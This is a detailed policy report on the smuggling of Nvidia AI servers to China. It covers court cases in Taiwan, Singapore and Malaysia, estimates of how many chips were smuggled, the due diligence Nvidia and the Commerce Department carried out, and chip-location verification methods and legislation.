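The accused allegedly got approval for the purchase through a company called Flying Tiger Technology. They then forged documents to persuade Nvidia and Super Micro that the servers would go into Taiwanese data centres, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, a report from Taipei. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an AP story, traces what happened to them next:

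| Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|
| 50 | Through Indonesia to China |
| 16 | Directly to China |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China |
| 56 | Still in Taiwan after a failed attempt to export them |

Prosecutors say that some of the defendants set up a company in Japan to handle the eight servers routed through that country, and that some created fake websites. 何 reports that Taiwanese customs stopped the last 56 servers after noticing irregularities.

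According to prosecutors, company staff were supposed to visit anyone buying more than eight such servers, so an order of 130 should have prompted a visit to the place where the machines were to be installed. The rule may have done little good because the person in charge of applying it was the Nvidia manager, whose family name is also Chang. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

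This case is awkward for Huang because the alleged culprits include an Nvidia manager, and Huang told the Senate that the leaks happened several sales after Nvidia's own. But it does not contradict his denial that Nvidia knowingly sold to diverters, because the charges include breach of trust and prosecutors treat Nvidia and Super Micro as companies misled by their own staff. The alleged conduct supports Huang's account only if nobody above the manager knew about it.

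Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of two of its employees, who no longer work there. According to 何, Huang had already publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance and urged the company to improve. He therefore knew months before the Senate hearing that smuggling by insiders at a server maker was a serious concern.

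### The 917 servers in Singapore

On 13 November 2026 Singapore's police charged Shi Bingzhe, a businessman, and two companies over 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Megaspeed is not one of the companies charged, though Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported the charges alongside Malaysia's inquiry into Megaspeed's subsidiary.

Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police say the two firms acquired the servers from another Singapore company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

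Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one for each transaction. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that police believe he had reasonable grounds to think the servers were the proceeds of a fraud by Aperia. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

The alleged fraud was false representation. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia. In July Singapore charged three Aperia group companies and Luxuriate Your Life. Four people also face charges. According to Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, Alan Wei was Aperia's chief executive, Jenny Lim its chief financial officer and Aaron Woon its head of sales, while Li Ming controlled Luxuriate Your Life. Police have also barred the sale of a house worth about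 S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

Singapore brought these charges under its own fraud and money-laundering laws rather than US export controls, so prosecutors need to show that somebody lied about the servers, but not that the servers went to China. In March 2025, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. Nobody has established that any of the 917 servers went to China, though it is an obvious candidate.

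Tan links the start of the case to an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries, but Shanmugam said it began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any country. Shanmugam's version is more likely to be right because his ministry oversees the police, but it also suits a government that wants to look independent of Washington.

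Aperia's suppliers could have caught the scheme by visiting the company after the first few deliveries. If Aperia had claimed to be the end user, it should have had trouble hiding that an average of about 22 servers left in each transaction. Sales records would have been less useful, because a Singapore billing address is very weak evidence of where a chip is. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in the quarter that ended in October 2024, but Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that goods delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The gap is not evidence of smuggling, since multinationals often pay through an office in one country for equipment they use in another.

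Governments could also have shared more of what they knew. Singapore asked for information about Super Micro during its investigations, which also covered Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The home affairs ministry added that it had investigated Alice Huang, one of Megaspeed's controllers, over possible offences in Singapore, not espionage.

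### Thirty servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 15 October 2026. They valued the shipment at 49.5 million ringgit (just over $12 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Goods in a free trade zone can wait for their next flight without formally entering the country, which makes the zone convenient for transshipment.

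Customs suspects a smuggling syndicate and has seized about $25 million worth of chips in cases linked to it. Officials said the 30 servers were going from one Asian country to another but named neither. The seizure is therefore good evidence that smugglers use Malaysia as a transit point, but weaker evidence that the servers were going to China. At about $400,000 each, the servers were worth far more than the H100 machines that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered, so they may have contained newer chips.

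Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export AI chips or move them through the country, but not to import them. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that Malaysian police opened an investigation into transit smuggling in April 2026. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, did not say whether they had found anything.

He also said the United States had raised its complaint through Malaysia's trade ministry. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had just said Malaysia had received no formal request from Washington or Singapore about Megaspeed. Both statements could be true if the American complaint was informal or about smuggling in general.

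Customs officers stopped the 30 servers in Malaysia and the 56 in Taiwan, whereas Super Micro's audits failed to stop Company-1. Officers have an advantage over a seller's auditors because they can open a box without the customer's permission. But they cannot search every shipment, and another 74 servers in the Taiwan case left the island. Customs announcements don't include the servers that officers miss.

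### Licensed companies with empty offices

Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has been able to license sales of the H200 to China. A company that could never get a licence might therefore try to obtain chips through one that has a licence. The chips would enter China lawfully and be diverted there.

The New York Times raised this possibility about two companies, New Matrix and Maginfra. The department had approved New Matrix to build H200s into servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). When reporters visited the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, they found an empty building with wires hanging in place of lights. The property managers had no record of the company. 彭's *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation, gives these details.

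New Matrix was about 17 months old and had almost no online record of doing business in China. Its founder, Li Bin, has links to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. Its office was empty, possibly because the young company had not moved in yet, but that would not explain why the landlord had never heard of it.

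Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server company, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same reporting. Maginfra's registered office was also empty. Inspur is also reportedly the parent of Aivres, which supplied Megaspeed. If both reports are correct, a company barred from buying Nvidia's chips was connected to two separate supply channels, one in Malaysia and one in China.

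About two dozen companies received licences, including Zhejiang Yindun, which has ties to military suppliers. Liza Tobin, an analyst quoted in the investigation, worried that chips meant for assembly into servers could reach forbidden networks.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confirmed part of this story to House investigators on 2 December. He said Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as facilitators for H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This may have an ordinary explanation, because somebody has to build Nvidia's chips into servers, and Chinese companies that used to buy from Inspur might well want its former engineers to do it. But the customers, rather than Nvidia, proposed the two firms, which should have made Nvidia look at them more carefully.

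When investigators asked about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The wording is the Republican majority's paraphrase, and he may have put it more cautiously.

A serious argument supports his doubt. Once Washington has allowed hundreds of thousands of H200s into China, it has little control over who uses them, and a legal buyer could run a military project on its own machines without moving any chips. Alperovitch similarly argues that Chinese law can compel any company to help the armed forces or intelligence services, so no buyer is truly civilian. He concludes that the United States should not license any advanced chips for China.

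The H200 policy, however, assumes that some Chinese buyers are safer than others, so the buyer must screen its customers, and Washington still blacklists individual companies such as Inspur. Those conditions are pointless if diversion within China does not matter, yet Teter had spent part of early 2026 collecting Chinese companies' edits to them. His doubt would be a reasonable criticism of the policy if he were an outsider, but he is the lawyer responsible for following it, which suggests that Nvidia might not have looked very hard.

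The Commerce Department had the best opportunity to catch a front company because it had to approve each licence. If officials had visited the registered address or phoned the landlord, they would have had reason to ask the question that reporters asked later. Nobody did, and part of the reason may be that the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was reportedly pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

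### Remote access

Remote access may give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggled servers do. It is not smuggling, because no hardware enters China. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half is roughly seven times the capacity in Megaspeed's largest known agreement, though not all of it runs AI chips. Alperovitch cites a plan by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to assemble Blackwell systems in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore firm.

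As of December 2026, a Chinese company can still lawfully rent restricted chips abroad, but large arrangements now need American approval. The November rule requires anyone who knowingly supplies AI chips to a data centre to get a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H200s or more. Data centres already above that threshold have until mid-February 2027, so their existing rentals appear to remain lawful for now. Below the threshold, the rental itself needs no licence, although new chips for Malaysia or Singapore usually do.

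Alperovitch points to an older rule that bars Americans from supporting Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programmes in any form and at any scale. According to 何, in August 2026 Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services more generally.

The main difficulty is identifying the users. Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose them. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Huang did not address these requirements when he answered Senator Kim about such users.

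The 49% limit is also much looser than the new rule. A cloud firm with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, but that would be more than six times the government's threshold. Megaspeed, an official Nvidia partner that rented mostly to Chinese customers, seems to have broken the 49% limit, if it applied at the time.

Alperovitch wants a law requiring cloud firms to check who their customers are. This would help most with companies that rent under their own names, as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly do. It would help less with shell companies, because cloud firms would be checking the same kind of paperwork that deceived the server makers.

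Smuggling continued while renting was largely legal and much less risky, so some buyers evidently wanted the hardware itself. They may have needed to keep their data inside China, or been unable to find a foreign cloud firm that would accept them. The November rule could create more such buyers, because a company that loses access to chips in Malaysia has a new reason to want them in China. It may also leave the region with fewer chips to rent or divert. Even before the rule came out, bankers told The Straits Times that about half the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled while lenders waited to see what Washington would do.

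## How many chips have been smuggled?

Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had been smuggled. Researchers' central estimates range from about 380,000 to 470,000 chips by the end of 2025, though the true total could plausibly be half or double that. The estimates do not cover 2026, so they leave out the smuggling that Huang said was still going on.

Most researchers count in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip can be as fast as several older ones combined. They divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15.

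### The main estimates

The newest full estimate comes from *Diversion and resale*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 actual chips. Epoch is 90% confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade and combined the results. At the export end, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Epoch guessed that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. A 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. The central estimate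 was 530,000.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of Epoch's list. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Megaspeed entry consists of 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the firm in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in other warehouses. Epoch allowed that none may have gone to China, which would shrink its list to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

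Epoch's list could also be far too short. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more than Epoch's list contains. The figure comes from two people who know her, and some of those chips may be the ones Megaspeed bought.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its central estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

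*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, estimates that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a 90% range of 193,500 to about 1.3 million. The charges alone raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

An older estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

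The agreement between these three estimates is weak confirmation because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based its count of Chinese sellers on the same CNAS work. A mistake by CNAS about how much a typical seller handles could therefore affect all three.

### How each method can go wrong

Seizures and criminal charges usually understate how many chips have been smuggled, because they cover only the smugglers who get caught. Malaysian customs seized 72 server units at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Together with the 30 servers from October, they were worth about $25 million, less than some individual brokers have reportedly sold in one order. Charges can also overstate the number when they include servers that never reached China,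 like the 56 that customs stopped in Taiwan.

Trade statistics don't depend on smugglers being caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have less reason to lie to Chinese authorities, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

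Some of that $3.2 billion gap may have innocent causes, such as servers without AI chips or differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. But the comparison misses shipments by other routes and those that smugglers declare to both countries as something else. Smugglers described the servers Malaysia seized in October as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

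Another method is to compare what a company bought with what it has installed, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed. This overstates smuggling if the missing machines are in a warehouse, and understates it if inspectors count dummy servers as real ones. Another check is whether there is enough electricity to run the machines. The buyer of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

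CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers may advertise chips they do not have, or several sellers may list the same chips. The listings also leave out private deals.

Epoch reports that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Such a premium is better evidence that chips are scarce than of how many have been smuggled. It could mean that few chips are getting through, or that many are and demand is even greater.

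Chinese companies probably understate their computing power, because admitting to using smuggled chips risks American sanctions. National figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear which operations officials counted. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The difference is larger than any of the central estimates of smuggling.

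### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors and customs officers often give only the value of a shipment, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Malaysia's 30 servers from October were worth about $12 million, or about $400,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would contain 50,000 chips at eight per server.

This calculation assumes that the Malaysian servers held eight chips each, that the Super Micro buyer paid a similar price for similar machines, and that all the money went on servers rather than networking equipment. Officials have not named the chips' maker or the buyer, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026).

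The price affects the estimate of smuggled chips most. The server units that Malaysia seized in June were worth only about $180,000 each at October's exchange rate, and Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay about $245,000 for an H100 server.

| Price per server | Chips for $2.5 billion | Chips for $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 (October seizure) | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| $245,000 (Megaspeed's H100 orders) | 82,000 | 17,000 |
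| $180,000 (June seizure) | 111,000 | 23,000 |

A price of $400,000 per eight-chip server could indicate Blackwells, but it could also be a black-market price for older chips. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, which is also $400,000 for every eight. The buyer in the Super Micro case paid the manufacturer's price, so 50,000 chips is probably too low. Epoch estimates 80,000, half of them B200s. That implies $250,000 per server, which seems low for a purchase with so many Blackwells, so the actual number may be between 50,000 and 80,000.

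None of these totals is the number of chips that reached China. Only the $510 million relates to specific diversions, but prosecutors also allege that "most" of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch therefore assumed that at least half of those servers, or $1.25 billion worth, went there.

### Compared with China's lawful supply

ChinaTalk added up all the computing power available to China at the end of 2025:

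| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used by remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

On these figures, China got about as much computing power from smuggled chips as from legal imports, and smuggled chips supplied a quarter of the computing power in the country. Under Epoch's higher estimate, the share is about a third. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would supply more computing power than all the chips China had made or legally imported.

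Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, had supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents since the start of 2024. Smugglers brought in most of their chips over the same two years, so they may have added nearly as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's supply is unlikely to far exceed the smuggled supply soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

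H100-equivalents measure only calculating speed, which biases the comparison. They undervalue the H20, which runs trained models well, and may overvalue Chinese chips if the chips do not perform as advertised. Smuggled chips may also be worth less than they appear, since Nvidia would not service them in a large cluster.

Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible globally, since Epoch's central estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it poorly describes what smuggling means for China.

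Legal sales did little to change the balance in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington approved their sale in December 2025. He also estimates that smuggling and remote access together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Who uses the smuggled chips?

The best-known allegation concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released the R1 model in early 2025. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers reportedly bought the servers for phantom data centres in South-East Asia.

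DeepSeek had said in its publications that it used only H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. It said this before the report about Blackwells, so the statement does not address that allegation. Gregory Allen told Congress that if DeepSeek admitted to having H100s in its data centre, it would be confessing to conduct illegal under US law. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to conceal any H100s, but that is not evidence that it did so. The Blackwell allegation would need support from documents or hardware.

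Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Other reported users are less prominent in AI. The 2,400 H100s were ordered for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell B300s turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom.

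There is less evidence of military use. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips came through little-known suppliers as part of much larger contracts. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported in November on purchases by institutions that the United States has blacklisted.

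Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, enough to be useful to a research group but far too few to train a leading model, although C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the total. The purchases are a good reason to suspect military research but do not prove it, because a university that works on missiles may also work on medical imaging, and a server contract seldom specifies which department will use the machine.

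### Is smuggling the smaller problem?

ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from remote access as from smuggled chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation, argued in May that it was inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting Chinese companies use the same chips remotely. The November rule has since limited large rentals.

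Lawful sales could also overtake smuggling quickly. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission have about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without weakening Beijing's drive to replace American chips.

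Smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American cloud firms, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

One reason ChinaTalk gives for discounting remote access is that delays in sending data abroad would make it unsuitable for large training runs. This is doubtful because during training the chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange data mainly with one another. A reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

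Smuggled chips give their owners more secrecy and control than rented ones. A foreign cloud firm can cut off a customer or hand over its records, but it cannot do either to someone using their own server in China. That matters more to a weapons laboratory than to an online retailer. Smuggling could therefore supply a minority of China's computing power and still be the main source of computing power for the users Washington most wants to stop.

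## Could Nvidia have known, and can chips be tracked?

Huang's defence that the supply chain is too complicated for one company to police is more convincing in the case of Greg Lui, the Californian reseller, than in that of Megaspeed. Nvidia had little chance of seeing what Lui allegedly did with the servers he bought, but its own staff inspected Megaspeed.

In his written statement, Huang describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags. Nvidia therefore accepts that it can learn a lot about a buyer, even if it cannot track every server after the sale.

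### What a seller can check

| Check | What it can show | How a smuggler can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Whether a Chinese parent company controls the customer | Shell companies and stand-in owners |
| Power and space at the stated data centre | Whether the customer could run what it is buying | False leases, or a believable plan to expand |
| Site visits | Whether the servers are there and working | Closed crates, dummy servers, or moving the stock after the visit |
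| Serial numbers | Whether a machine is the one this customer bought | Moving the labels to dummies |
| Service requests | Whether someone in China wants help with a chip sold elsewhere | Using an independent repairer |

A simple check of Megaspeed's power supply would have raised questions. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and Blackwell servers draw more, so Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would have needed at least 170 megawatts before cooling. Its known agreements in Malaysia covered only 96 megawatts, with another 100 proposed for 2026. Even allowing for other sites and unfinished buildings, that gap was reason to ask in mid-2025 where the rest of the chips were going to run.

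Serial numbers are useful however many companies handle a server. If Nvidia records which chips it sold to each server maker, and the server maker records who bought each machine, investigators can use the two lists to trace a chip found in Shanghai back to the buyer who passed it on. This works only after somebody finds the chip. A number stored electronically in the chip is more reliable than one on a sticker, which can be removed with a hair dryer, as in the Super Micro case.

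Some chips always fail in a large data centre, so a customer running thousands of them should report faults regularly. If its service records show almost none, the chips may be in storage or with someone who cannot ask for help.

### The government's warning signs

Senator Kennedy asked Huang whether his relationship with a woman whose firm was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had raised any red flags. "No red flags," Huang replied, according to AP. Kennedy was asking about the affair, but exporters also use "red flags" to mean signs that a buyer may not be what it seems.

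BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips on 13 May 2025. Its warning signs include a customer that received no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them. BIS also advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and whether its ultimate parent is in China. Its older, general list of warning signs for exporters includes a buyer that turns down routine installation or maintenance, and a freight company named as the final destination.

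Megaspeed fits several of these warning signs. It did not exist as an independent company in October 2022, it came out of a Chinese group, and it had far more hardware than it was running. But many legitimate cloud firms also started after 2022, because demand for AI computing took off then. The signs were a reason to ask Megaspeed more questions, and Nvidia did ask some, particularly about ownership.

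The date of the guidance helps Nvidia a little. BIS issued it two days before the end of the six-week rush in which Megaspeed made most of its purchases, too late for Nvidia to apply it to most of those orders. But Nvidia did not need the guidance to see the problem, because by then US officials had told it about the unopened boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site and had asked for records.

Nvidia therefore had enough information by late 2024 to slow its sales to Megaspeed or make them conditional on a full count, but it did not have proof of smuggling. Whether such warnings legally amount to knowledge is a separate question.

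### Fifty missing Blackwells

Teter indicated to House investigators that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This is the Republican majority's paraphrase of a hedged answer, so it may not describe a fixed Nvidia rule.

Nvidia's tolerance of 50 chips is defensible for a very large customer. Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 Blackwells, so 50 missing chips would be less than 0.1% of them and could easily be a counting error. For a customer with 100 chips, the same tolerance would mean ignoring the loss of half. Fifty Blackwells would fill about six servers, worth more than $2 million. C4ADS found only 56 restricted chips in its search of Chinese university purchases, so a smuggler supplying a weapons laboratory might not need more than 50.

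The tolerance does not explain what happened at Megaspeed, where Nvidia's inspectors had at one point seen only a few thousand of the Blackwells.

Teter also acknowledged that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about a sales block, which is harder to defend. Nvidia knows who its server makers are, and sending them a list of names is simple, though it might have worried about tipping off a suspect or accusing a customer without proof.

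### Locating a chip by timing

Location verification, meaning any technical method of checking where a chip is after its sale, could be used between inspections. The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 km per millisecond. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question and times the reply. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond allows for at most 100 km of distance:

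maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 20 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 2,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a computer in Singapore in less than 38 milliseconds. A reply in slightly under 20 milliseconds would rule out all of China, because the southern tip of Hainan is just under 2,000 km from Singapore. Megaspeed's site at Sedenak is about 50 km from Singapore, so chips that were really there should easily reply that fast.

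The test can show that a chip is outside China, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is there. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to respond could be in Shanghai, or it could be in Malaysia on a congested line or a cable that takes a long detour.

Cheating is hard because a smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. He could instead have a computer in Malaysia answer for the chip. To prevent that, the question can include a random number that the chip has to sign with a secret key stored inside it. The computer in Malaysia would then have to send the number to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, which would add about 38 milliseconds and reveal that the chip was farther away.

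Location checks are less precise on real networks than the formula suggests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between nearby warehouses.

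The larger weakness is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to the internet. Even honest customers may leave servers in their boxes for months, and smugglers can keep theirs offline permanently. A seller would therefore need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as requiring customers to connect them within a set time or show them to an inspector.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

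Customers install Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool, on each server. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the program reports to an Nvidia service, where the customer can see all its enrolled machines almost in real time. Nvidia designed the tool largely for maintenance. It tracks power use, temperature, performance and errors, and it inventories the chips.

To locate chips, the software uses data about the network and the server's configuration rather than GPS, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that it also uses communication delays. Nvidia told Wccftech that the result indicates which country a chip is operating in.

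The software can also check a chip's identity and integrity cryptographically, a process called attestation. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says this is available only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases are Hoppers, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The software monitors Hoppers too, but their reports are easier to fake without attestation.

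In December 2025 Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as software that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date. The tool apparently remains optional for everyone else.

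The requirement targets the right kind of firm, since Megaspeed was one. It would not apply to an American reseller like EarthMade, or to a company that poses as an ordinary end user, as Flying Tiger allegedly did in Taiwan. Coverage is also still small. Nvidia puts it at more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

Relying on customers to run the software is also a problem. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, but a smuggler could install it only on the servers it has kept and claim that the others are still in crates. Nvidia could still compare the number of chips sold with the number reporting to decide which customers to inspect and roughly how many machines to ask to see. That comparison would have been a much better basis for inspecting Megaspeed than a count of boxes.

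Huang conceded at the hearing that some customers and countries might refuse the software. A customer's refusal is easier to handle than a country's, because Nvidia can decline to sell to that customer. A buyer's willingness to give up scarce chips rather than disclose which country they are in would also be a useful warning sign. Many customers will probably accept the software, which is free. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

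A government's refusal would be more serious. Officials may not want an American company's software reporting from their country's data centres, particularly if those data centres do government work. Nvidia has tried to reassure them by saying that the service only reads data, cannot change anything on the chip and contains no kill switch or backdoor, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*. These limits make the service easier to accept, but they also mean Nvidia could not disable a chip that turned up in China.

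### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, lists the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi among the other original backers. A House committee approved an amended text 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

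The requirement has become looser since then. The original text, Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the department 180 days to make exporters fit chips with location verification. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August extended this to a year and required licence holders to notify the government. Another draft filed with the committee defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include regular audits at the approved site as well as timing checks. It would also accept certificates from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips.

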